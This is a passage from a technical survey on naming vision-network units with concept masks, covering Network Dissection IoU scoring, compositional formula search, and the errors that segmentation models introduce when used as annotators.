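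The original COCO masks provide no evidence about concepts outside the 80 categories. They don't cover walls, wheels or wood, so a unit that detects wheels would at best match "car" or "bicycle". A later extension, COCO-Stuff, adds background materials and surfaces such as grass and sky. COCO's outlines are often loose polygons, and workers missed some objects. In crowded pictures, they outlined only some of the objects of a class and marked the rest as one region, so researchers have to decide whether to count that region as the concept or exclude it. Several later projects, including COCO-ReM in 2024, redrew masks to correct loose outlines and add missing objects.

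Part datasets fill one of COCO's gaps. PartImageNet outlines parts such as heads, wings and tyres on photographs from ImageNet, using a fixed list of parts for each broad group of objects. If a listed part is unmarked, it was usually hidden or the annotators missed it. They did not consider parts outside the list. A network trained on ImageNet was probably trained on many of these photographs, so the concern about memorised images applies here too.

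CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, has much more detailed concepts but less information about location. Its 2011 version contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 attributes, such as "has a hooked bill" or "has a yellow belly". Mechanical Turk workers chose the attributes for each photograph and recorded how sure they were, with the option to answer "not visible". The attributes apply to the whole bird. CUB also marks the positions of 15 body parts, but with single points rather than masks. A researcher can therefore check whether a unit's strongest activation lies near the belly, but cannot calculate an IoU with "yellow belly" from these labels alone.

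CUB is unusually informative because workers could answer "not visible", which separates a bird without a yellow belly from one whose belly is behind a branch. Researchers often discard this distinction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) replaced individual workers' answers with the majority answer for the species, because individual answers are noisy, and kept 112 attributes that were common enough. If most photographs of a species are labelled "yellow belly", all of them receive that label, including those that show the bird from behind.

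This removes many careless answers, and it suits a model that must predict attributes from the species as a whole. But it introduces an error when testing a unit, because a CUB photograph may have the label "yellow belly" when no belly is in view. A unit that correctly stays inactive on that photograph would lose credit for it. Broden has the opposite error, since a photograph may show a chair leg that has no label.

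| Source | Concepts | What carries the label | What a missing label usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, objects | Open list | Pixels | Absent or overlooked |
| ADE20K, parts in training images | Open list | Pixels | Often never checked |
| Pascal-Part | Fixed parts for some classes | Pixels | Hidden or missed if on the list, otherwise never checked |
| OpenSurfaces | Materials | Pixels | Often never outlined |
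| COCO | 80 object categories | Pixels | Absent or missed if on the list, otherwise never checked |
| CUB, workers' answers | 312 bird attributes | Whole bird | Judged absent, or not visible |
| CUB, majority answers | 112 bird attributes | Whole species | Uncommon in the species, though perhaps present in this bird |

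## Scoring a unit against concept masks

Researchers can use concept masks to name a unit and score how well the name fits. Most still use the method that Network Dissection introduced. The score depends on what the unit responds to, but also on how much of the images the concept covers, how coarse the unit's activation map is, and how many concepts a name may combine.

### The procedure

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it were a segmentation model and measure how well it marks each of Broden's 1,197 concepts. The network needs no retraining. For one unit, the steps are:

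1. Run the network on all of Broden's images and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Pool the values from every grid position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values.
4. Count a pixel as active if its value reaches the threshold.
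5. Compute the IoU with every concept.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Each unit has its own threshold because activations differ in scale from one unit to the next. If *M* is the set of active pixels in an image and *L* the set of pixels with the concept label, the score is

IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|,

where both sums run over the images that have at least one label from the concept's category. The division comes after the summing, so an image in which the concept is large counts for more than one in which it is small. A unit that finds cars in close-ups and misses most distant ones can still score well.

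Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, the concept covers 12,000, and the two overlap on 3,000. The union is 5,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/14,000 = 0.214. This is more than five times the cut-off, although the unit is active on only a quarter of the concept's pixels and 40% of the pixels it is active on lie outside the concept.

A unit can reach the cut-off of 0.04 with little overlap. If the unit and the concept cover equal areas, they need to share only about 8% of those areas. The cut-off is still well above chance, since an unrelated unit should score less than 0.005 at this threshold. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The choice of cut-off therefore matters more for a claim about one unit than for a comparison of networks.

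*Network Dissection* compares layers by their number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units that all detect dogs count as one.

### The highest score that the threshold allows

Suppose that a unit fires at a fraction *q* of positions and that a concept covers a larger fraction *p*. The overlap cannot be larger than *q* and the union cannot be smaller than *p*, so

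IoU ≤ *q*/*p*.

In the example above, the ceiling is 5,000/12,000, or 0.417. When the concept covers less than the unit's active area, the same argument gives a ceiling of *p*/*q*. With *q* fixed at 0.5%, the size of the concept alone determines the best possible score:

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
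| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

A unit must score above 0.04 to count as a detector, so no unit can be a detector for a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels. If sky covered 15%, a unit that fired only on sky would score at most 0.033. Its weaker activations might cover the rest of the sky, but the threshold discards them. Scores for different concepts are also hard to compare. An IoU of 0.09 is close to the maximum for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels but poor for one that covers 0.5%.

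The limit depends on which images count towards the score. The threshold makes a unit fire at 0.5% of positions across all of Broden, but the IoU for an object uses only images with object labels. If those made up half the dataset and an object unit never fired on the other half, *q* would be 1% on the images that count, and the limit would rise from 12.5% to 25%. A unit that fires mostly on the excluded images would have a lower limit. Interpolation can also change *q* slightly, because the threshold comes from the original grid rather than the enlarged map.

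Colours are a simpler case because every pixel has a colour label, so all the images count. Each of the eleven colours covers 9.1% of the pixels on average, which gives a ceiling of about 0.055. Common colours such as black or grey may well cover more than 12.5%, and then no unit could qualify as a detector for them, however closely it followed the colour.

### Small objects on a coarse grid

In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer reduces a 224-pixel-wide photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A unit's activation can show roughly where a small object is, but interpolating the grid cannot recover the object's outline.

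Suppose a 16-by-16-pixel object is centred on one grid point, and the unit responds there but has zero activation at all neighbouring points. If the peak activation is twice the threshold, interpolation produces an active patch of about 630 pixels that covers the object's 256 pixels, and the IoU for that image is 0.41. If the peak is four times the threshold, the patch grows to about 1,650 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.15. The unit responds at the object's location in both cases, but the stronger response gets a lower score.

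Low scores for lamps or door handles may therefore result from the coarse grid rather than a wrong label. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, so grid size can also explain part of a difference in IoU between layers. The patch also covers part of whatever is next to the object, which slightly inflates the scores of neighbouring concepts.

### Agreement with human descriptions

The rater study by Zhou and colleagues, in which texture names did poorly, compared the automatic names with human phrases for units in all five convolutional layers of the AlexNet. Three people described the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. The researchers used the most common description or, when the three disagreed, the one its writer was most confident about. They kept only the units whose description other raters accepted as valid. Raters then saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted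 and said whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing if a person or the program had supplied it.

| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Human phrases accepted | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names did best in the last layer, where most units respond to objects, parts and scenes. In the first layer, nearly all the describable units responded to colours or textures, and Bau and colleagues say that Broden's colour and texture labels are enough to describe only a minority of them. Some automatic names were too specific, such as "crosswalk" for a fourth-layer unit that people had described as "horizontal lines".

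The comparison somewhat favours the human phrases, because the researchers had already removed units whose phrases a first group of raters rejected. It also tests less than the IoU does, because raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most.

### Mixing the units of a layer

A dataset with 1,197 concepts might supply a plausible name for almost any unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. Each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the weights formed a random rotation. A rotation preserves distances and later layers can undo it, so the rotated layer contains exactly the same information, and a network that reverses the rotation gives the same answers.

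The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. These results are evidence against the view, held by some researchers at the time, that single units were no more interpretable than random mixtures. If that were true, the rotation should have changed which concepts appeared but not how many.

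They also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from scratch, once with the original activations and once with rotated ones. Accuracy on scenes was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The rotation helps test whether units got their names by chance. The rotated units were scored with the same images, 1,197 candidate concepts and cut-off, so if chance explained most of the names, about as many concepts should have had a detector after the rotation as before it. The experiment does not show that single units are the best place to look for concepts, because a random mixture of units is unlikely to match a concept even if some carefully chosen mixture would match it better than any single unit. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such mixtures.

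One of the mixtures, a rotated unit named for heads, also shows why the dataset-wide score is useful. Its top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original head unit.

### Formulas in place of single concepts

A single concept can be too narrow to describe a unit. Network Dissection labeled unit 106 of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed explanations to combine concepts. The best ten-concept formula for this unit included bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, excluded football fields and railings, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, for which Broden has no single label.

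A compositional explanation is a logical formula that combines concept masks pixel by pixel. OR marks pixels that have either label, AND marks pixels that have both, and AND NOT removes the second concept's pixels from the first concept's mask. The rest of the scoring stays the same.

Trying every formula takes too long, so Mu and Andreas use *beam search*. The search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It joins each of them to every other concept with each operator, scores the results, keeps the best ten, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

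Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 40 of the units (31%) fired for at least some unrelated things. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- For 50 units, the words in the formula had an obvious connection, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28 units, the things looked alike although the words seemed unrelated. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the unit detected vertical rails, which Broden does not label.
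- For 10 units, the formula narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

In the second group, the formula is useful as a clue but wrong if read literally. Someone has to look at the pictures to see that the unit responds to rails, not buses.

### Why longer formulas score higher

A search that allows three concepts also considers every formula with one or two, so raising the maximum length cannot lower the best score. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of the 512 units in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer.

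A short calculation shows how little a new concept has to contribute. Let *I* be the number of shared pixels and *U* the size of the union. Adding a concept with OR brings in *i* new pixels on which the unit is active and *e* on which it is not. The *i* pixels were already part of the union because the unit fired there, so the IoU changes from *I*/*U* to (*I* + *i*)/(*U* + *e*). This is an improvement whenever

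*i*/*e* > *I*/*U*.

In the earlier example, *I*/*U* was 3,000/14,000, or 0.214. Adding a concept with 1,000 pixels elsewhere raises the IoU to 3,200/14,800 = 0.216, even though the unit fires on only 200 (20%) of those pixels. The lower the IoU, the easier it is to raise this way. At the mean single-concept IoU of 0.059, a new concept raises the score if the unit fires on at least 5.6% of its pixels.

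That is still eleven times the 0.5% expected by chance, so a concept that helps usually has some connection with the unit's firing. But the connection can be trivial. If a unit detects tennis courts and its coarse activation map also covers the net, adding "OR net" may raise the score.

Longer formulas can also fit peculiarities of the labels. Suppose an annotator called some pickup trucks "car" and others "truck". A unit that detects pickups would score better with "car OR truck" than with either concept alone, and a reader might conclude that the unit responds to all cars and trucks. Testing on a held-out part of the dataset would not expose the mistake, because the same labeling habits affect both parts.

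Held-out images help against formulas that fit by chance, a risk that is larger than for single concepts because there are more candidates. With 1,105 concepts and three operators, there are about 12 billion ways to write a three-concept formula, though many are equivalent. Yan and colleagues' margin of error for accuracy depends on this number only through its logarithm, so with 10,000 images it rises from 2.3 percentage points for single concepts to 3.7 for three-concept formulas. For IoU, where perhaps 500 of those images count, it rises from 10 to 16 points, which is larger than most of the scores in question. These are worst-case margins, but Mu and Andreas report the scores that their search maximised.

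Some evidence suggests that longer formulas also describe real behaviour. Mu and Andreas found that ResNet-18 classified scenes more accurately on images where units with a high IoU were active (*r* = 0.31). This correlation grew with the length of the formulas, which would not be expected if the added concepts only fitted noise. But the correlation describes the layer as a whole and does not confirm any particular formula.

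To compare explanations, Makinwa and colleagues propose taking the images that contain the concept and computing the share in which the unit fires on it. By this measure, a single concept scored higher than a three-concept formula for 56% of the units in ResNet-18. However, the measure tends to favour short explanations. If no image contains both *A* and *B*, the score for "*A* OR *B*" is a weighted average of the scores for *A* and *B*, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

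### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards partial formulas that score poorly. It leaves a concept that ranks eleventh on its own out of the starting set, even if that concept would have been the best basis for a longer formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula among those that add one concept at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT, up to a fixed length. For each partial formula, the search uses pixel counts to calculate an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that longer versions could reach. If one formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the search can drop the first without testing its extensions.

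The researchers compared this search with a beam search that kept five formulas at each step, using Broden and at most three concepts per formula. The beam search missed the best explanation for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161, all trained on scenes. Among the units where the two searches disagreed, the mean IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161.

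The best formula can differ in meaning from the one beam search finds. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", had an IoU of 0.040 and does not require the sink to be white.

In other cases, two formulas have the same score but make different claims. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but "ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and no image in the dataset has both. The exclusion therefore removes no ball-pit pixels, so the score provides no evidence for it. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, and the dataset does contain flowers in dining rooms. Readers of a formula with AND NOT should therefore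 check that the two concepts occur together in the dataset.

To guarantee the best match, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit for ResNet-18. A plain beam search took slightly longer, but one that used the new estimates took two minutes. At that rate, the optimal search would need about 34 days for a layer of 512 units on a single graphics card. The search also finds the best match to the labels including their errors.

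### Weaker activations

All the scores so far use only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the search to weaker activations. They used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. Five searches per unit would have been slow, so they first estimated each formula's best possible IoU from the sizes and positions of its masks and skipped formulas that could not have the highest IoU. This cut the time per search from over an hour to less than two minutes.

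Some units became more selective as their activation increased. Unit 455 responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings at higher activations. Other units responded to different concepts in different ranges. The formulas for unit 368 included windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), uses the same five ranges and formulas of up to three concepts. Both studies scored ResNet-18 units against ADE20K's human masks:

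| Range | Mean IoU, La Rosa and colleagues | Mean IoU, La Rosa and Gilpin | Ranges with a default formula, La Rosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.219 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.132 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.102 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.070 | 0% |

The weakest activations have the highest scores, but their formulas are the least informative. Many are lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks and found such formulas in every activation range. They therefore regard them as defaults that the search returns when activations have no particular meaning.

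Large areas overlap a lot by chance, which probably explains the high scores. If a range covered a random third of all positions, it would have an IoU of about 0.25 with any formula that covered half of them. The cut-off of 0.04 only makes sense for a unit that fires on very few positions. For wider ranges, the score from an untrained network is a better baseline, because it measures how much overlap the search can find when the network has learned nothing.

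## Segmentation models as annotators

Scores such as IoU require a mask for every concept in every image, and people draw masks slowly. An *annotator model*, which for images is usually a segmentation model, can draw them instead. A closed-vocabulary segmentation model can mark only the concepts it learned in training, while an open-vocabulary one accepts words that the user supplies. Both reduce the labeling work, but their mistakes affect the score.

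### A fixed list of concepts

In 2020, Bau and colleagues named the units of the scene classifier in which they found the aeroplane detector. To do this, they annotated the Places365 validation photographs with Unified Perceptual Parsing, a closed-vocabulary segmentation network trained on ADE20K. The network marked objects, parts and materials, and software assigned the colours, as in Broden.

The segmentation network had learned only a minority of the annotator's 1,825 concepts. Bau and colleagues list 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, which add up to 1,823. To find units that respond to one side of an object, they split the box around each marked object into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted each half as a part. Four halves for each of 335 objects make 1,340 parts, which leaves only about 112, such as wheels, that the network had learned to recognise.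 If the network mistook a sofa for a bed, all four halves would be mislabelled too.

The network's masks had a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages weight rare and common classes equally, so the network may be much better at common things. Even a unit that detects a concept perfectly can't get a perfect score against imperfect masks. If a unit fired on exactly the pixels that show a lamp, its IoU with the network's lamp masks would equal the network's own IoU for lamps, which would be 0.234 if lamps were of average difficulty. The aeroplane unit's score of 0.09 is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, although the network may well mark aeroplanes better than the average object.

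Segmentation models let researchers label images generated during an experiment. In one test, Bau and colleagues switched on door units in an image generator at each position of an 8-by-8 grid, for 10,000 generated pictures, and counted the new door pixels. This produced up to 640,000 edited pictures, far more than people could outline by hand.

### Words that the user supplies

Open-vocabulary segmentation models usually build on a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give matching images and text similar vectors. The segmentation model scores how well each word on a list fits each pixel, then labels the pixel with the best-scoring word. La Rosa and Gilpin used one such model, CAT-Seg, in their study of open-vocabulary explanations.

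The user first writes one or more lists of concepts, each at one level of detail, such as objects on one list and parts on another. CAT-Seg labels the whole probing dataset once per list, so each pixel gets one label from each list. La Rosa and Gilpin then split every label map into one binary mask per concept and search for formulas in five activation ranges per unit, as with human-annotated masks.

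CAT-Seg must give every pixel a word from the list. If the list has no word for a fountain, the fountain's pixels get the best-fitting alternative, and a unit that responds to fountains may get the wrong name. Gaps in the vocabulary therefore produce wrong labels, whereas in Broden a pixel may be unmarked because nobody looked for the concept. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest adding catch-all words such as "background" and "other", but these help only if the segmentation model learned to use them.

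The label a model assigns also depends on the other words on the list. If "cat" and "animal" are on the same list, a cat can have only one of the two labels, and which one it gets depends on the model's training data. Each level of detail therefore needs its own list. Adding a word can change the labels of uncertain pixels unrelated to it, so the user has to regenerate the masks for the whole list.

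Open vocabularies have practical limits too. CAT-Seg has to hold a score for every word at every pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin would like to test the 10,000 most common English words, but this would take about 10 gigabytes for one 512 by 512 pixel image, at four bytes per score. Most of these models also insert each word into fixed sentences such as "a photo of a ...", which suit objects better than patterns. When La Rosa and Gilpin changed the sentences, both the masks and the explanations got worse.

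Computing time is less of a problem. On one graphics card, CAT-Seg labelled a typical dataset in 15 to 20 minutes. The search for formulas took up to two minutes per unit, or up to 17 hours for a 512-unit layer.

### Scores from human and model masks

ADE20K has human masks, so researchers can compare them directly with a model's. La Rosa and Gilpin took the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and searched for formulas using three sets of masks: one drawn by people, one from CAT-Seg, and one from Mask2Former, a closed-vocabulary model trained on COCO. They gave CAT-Seg ADE20K's list of 150 names, so it had the same vocabulary as the annotators.

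| Activation range | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, Mask2Former | Mean IoU, CAT-Seg | Concepts shared by human and CAT-Seg explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that replacing human masks with CAT-Seg's causes no significant loss of quality. In the strongest range, CAT-Seg's masks gave a higher average, 0.079 against 0.070. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation across units, which was 0.044 in both cases, but with 512 units it is probably not due to chance.

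The two average IoUs are measured against different masks, 0.079 against CAT-Seg's and 0.070 against those drawn by people, so the higher score does not show that CAT-Seg's masks led to better explanations. The other two scores may help explain the difference. With CAT-Seg's masks, the share of firing explained rose from 18.3% to 21.4%, while the share of concept detected hardly changed (13.7% and 13.9%). This would happen if the chosen concepts covered a larger area in CAT-Seg's masks, perhaps because CAT-Seg labels pixels that people left blank. It could also happen if CAT-Seg and the ResNet-18 made some of the same mistakes.

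A fairer test would score both sets of formulas against the same human masks, preferably on images that neither search used. ADE20K makes this possible, but La Rosa and Gilpin do not report one.

They repeated the comparison on six more datasets with human masks, using 50 random units. In the strongest range, the averages differed by at most 0.005 on five of them. The exception was Pascal VOC, where the average fell from 0.077 with human masks to 0.051 with CAT-Seg's. Pascal VOC has labels for only 20 kinds of object, such as "sheep" and "sofa", so people left most of each photograph unmarked. CAT-Seg probably had to give walls and grass one of the 20 names. This fits the results in the weakest range, where formulas covered 9% of the units' active area when based on human masks and 28% when based on CAT-Seg's.

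La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate explanations for the strongest range. Participants scored how many of the concepts in a formula appeared in the regions where the unit fired, how many had the right level of detail, and how many helped tell scenes apart, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

| Source of masks | Appears in the active regions | Right level of detail | Useful for the task |
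|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Mask2Former | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |

Ratings of explanations from human masks and from CAT-Seg's masks did not differ significantly. Mask2Former's explanations were rated significantly worse on level of detail, probably because COCO's vocabulary lacks many of the things in scenes. But each average covers only six or seven units, because the 60 questions about this network were split across three sources and three scores, and each question concerned a different unit. The participants also never compared two explanations of the same unit. The ratings therefore suggest that CAT-Seg's explanations look about as plausible as those from human masks, but they cannot show that the two sources give a unit the same meaning.

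### Different explanations with similar scores

The last column of the first table shows that explanations from the two sources often differ. In the strongest range, they shared only 56% of their concepts, so in a formula of three concepts, more than one differs on average. The higher overlap in the weaker ranges is not very reassuring, because the search tends to return the same default formulas for many units there.

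La Rosa and Gilpin examined the mismatched concepts with the help of WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. They looked for a common broader term for each pair, replaced the narrower terms with it, and generated new masks. After three rounds, this had reduced ADE20K's 150 concepts to 101. They also measured how often mismatched concepts occurred together in the images that activated the explanation:

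- Differences in level of detail accounted for 12% of all concepts. WordNet could unify 4%. The other 8% were pairs that occurred together in more than three quarters of the images, such as "mountain" and "hill".
- Another 17% were pairs that occurred together in more than half of the images.
- The remaining 19% rarely or never occurred together.

These shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% that an overlap of 56% would leave.

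Some mismatches are harmless. Human masks led to the name "cdplayer" for one unit and CAT-Seg's masks to "videoplayer", but the unit probably responds to boxy electronic equipment of either kind. Others are plain errors that a researcher can easily catch by looking at the images. For example, CAT-Seg often marked upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute most of the 17% and the 19% to missing vocabulary. The units respond to something not among the 150 concepts, such as a visual pattern, and each set of masks leads to a different, poorly fitting name. More accurate masks for the same 150 concepts would not fix this.

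An overlap of 56% is also hard to judge without knowing how much two human annotators would agree. As the relabelling of ADE20K showed, people can give the same object different names. Many formulas have nearly the same IoU, so a small change in the masks can affect which one has the highest. Researchers could find out how much of the mismatch is due to CAT-Seg by running the search on two independent sets of human masks.

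### Combining a mask with a presence check

A second model can reduce false masks by checking whether the concept is in the picture at all. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for concepts such as "beard". A segmentation model draws a mask for each concept, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers yes or no to whether the concept is present. If the answer is no, the mask is set to zero everywhere; otherwise it is unchanged.

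An example with invented numbers shows how much it can help to check the masks with a vision-language model. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 images contain a lamp. The segmentation model finds all 200 but also marks a lamp in 980 other images, so 17% of the images with a lamp mask contain a lamp. The vision-language model detects a lamp in 180 of the 200 images that have one and in 5% of the images that don't. If the two models' errors are unrelated, 49 of the 980 false masks remain after the check, and 79% of the remaining masks are on images with a lamp. But if both models mistake the same round white objects for lamps, the vision-language model might accept half of the false masks. Then 490 would remain, and only 27% of the remaining masks would be on images with a lamp.

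The check can only remove masks, so a lamp that the segmentation model missed stays unmarked. A yes answer does not confirm that the mask is in the right place. In the calculation, the check also deleted the correct masks of 20 lamps.

Ding and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the labels, so errors matter more than they do in a test. Researchers usually name SAE features after training, but Concept-SAE assigns concepts to some features beforehand and trains each of these to predict the yes-or-no label and the mask for its concept. If the annotators regularly label shadows on the chin as beards, the "beard" feature will learn to respond to shadows. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that annotation errors could impose a misleading interpretation on the network, and expect the problem to shrink as annotator models improve. They do not report how accurate the masks were.

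### Segmenters that take one phrase at a time

Newer models combine the two steps. The third version of Meta's Segment Anything Model, described in *SAM 3* (2025), takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object. A part of the network called the presence head predicts whether the concept is in the image, so the parts that locate objects don't have to. The training data had 4 million different concept labels, including hard negatives (phrases that could plausibly describe an image but don't).

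*CoCo-SAM3* (2026) sets out the calculation. For a phrase *s*, the model computes a number *a* at each pixel *x* and turns it into a probability between 0 and 1,

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*x*))),

along with one confidence value for the presence of *s* in the whole image. The words do not compete as they do in CAT-Seg. A pixel can belong to both "cat" and "animal", or to nothing if no phrase fits. The disadvantage is that nothing stops "car" and "truck" from both claiming the same van. The user also has to choose how confident the model must be before a mask counts, and a stricter cut-off removes false masks at the cost of losing some real ones.

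*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses SAM 3 to find SAE features for a given concept in SDXL, an image generator. Baker generates pictures from prompts that name the concept and has SAM 3 mark it in each picture. The generator's activations form a coarser grid than the masks, so a grid cell counts as positive only if more than half of its pixels are in the mask. This removes thin objects that never fill half a cell. Baker then ranks the features by how much more active they are on the concept than on other concepts, and keeps the smallest set that lets a simple classifier separate positive from negative cells almost as well as it can with all the features.

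Empty masks are a weak point of this procedure. Every prompt names the concept, so if SAM 3 finds no bird in a picture generated from a bird prompt, either the generator failed to draw one or SAM 3 missed it. Baker leaves such pictures out of the ranking but counts all their cells as negative examples for the classifier. If SAM 3 missed a bird, the bird's cells train the classifier to treat birds as background. Leaving these pictures out of both steps would avoid the error.

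SAM 3 misses some concepts more often than others. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) finds that, for phrases such as "shadow" and "transparent object", the model has more information internally than its detections show. Additional training of copies of SAM 3's last blocks made some of this information usable, and the resulting model scored higher than the other promptable models in the comparison on all seven tasks. An empty mask for "shadow" from the standard version is therefore weak evidence that a picture has no shadows.

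Meta reports that SAM 3 is twice as accurate as earlier systems at finding every object that matches a phrase. That is a good reason to prefer it to older annotators, but researchers can't learn from a general benchmark how often its masks are wrong for their own concepts and images, especially when the images are generated. They can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample by hand, including images with empty masks.

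### Mistakes that the annotator and the probed network share

Annotator mistakes that are unrelated to the network under study mostly lower the scores of good explanations, but mistakes that the annotator and the network share can raise the scores of bad ones. Suppose an annotator was trained mainly on images of boats with a wake behind them and marks the wake as part of the boat. In one picture, the boat covers 400 pixels and the wake 200. Unit R fires on exactly the boat. Unit S fires on 320 pixels of the boat and 180 of the wake.

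| | IoU with a correct boat mask | IoU with the annotator's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unit R | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unit S | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The annotator's mask reverses the ranking, so the unit that responds to wakes looks like the better boat detector. This example is plausible given the confusion between boats and water that Kolesnikov and Lampert studied.

An annotator and the network it is used to test can share mistakes for several reasons. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, the annotator was trained on ADE20K and the network on Places365. Some of ADE20K's photographs come from Places, so both may have been trained on the same images, though with different labels. Pretraining can also link them. At least four of the five open-vocabulary annotators that La Rosa and Gilpin tried use CLIP, so using them to test units in CLIP would mean comparing CLIP with masks produced partly by CLIP itself.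 One of the networks that Ding and colleagues study was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, and vision-language models are usually trained on similar data. Even two models with no training images in common may both have learned to associate boats with wakes.

The evidence that this affects scores is indirect. La Rosa and Gilpin tried OpenSeeD, an open-vocabulary annotator that has the same image backbone as Mask2Former and was also trained on COCO. On ADE20K, these two annotators gave almost the same average IoU in the strongest range, 0.064 and 0.065, while the other four gave 0.075 to 0.082. They suggest that the shared backbone recognises the same regions. But on Pascal VOC the two averages were 0.057 and 0.084, so sharing a backbone and training data does not always lead to similar scores. The study also compared two annotators with each other, not an annotator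 with the network it is used to test.

Images with human masks allow a more direct test. Researchers could measure how often the unit fires on pixels that the annotator marked as "boat" and people did not. They would compare this rate with the rate on other non-boat pixels at the same distance from a boat, because a coarse activation map spills over an object's edges anyway. If the unit fires much more often on the annotator's false boat pixels, both models make the same mistake, and the unit's score is too high. Repeating the test on a network with different training data would help show whether the shared mistake comes from the training data or from wakes that look like boats.

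If human masks are unavailable, researchers can switch to an annotator with a different backbone and different training data and see whether the explanation changes. Agreement between two annotators that both use CLIP would be weak evidence. Researchers can also use computer-generated scenes, since the rendering software can label each pixel with the object it belongs to, but a network trained on photographs may respond differently to these scenes.

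Labels that people made for another purpose can also help. Bau and colleagues tested the aeroplane unit on ImageNet, where people had assigned the class labels, so the segmentation network's mistakes could not have inflated the result. But such labels apply to the whole image, so they cannot show that a mask extends too far. Unit S would pass such a test because it fires in pictures of boats, whether or not it also fires on their wakes.

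## Token labels in text

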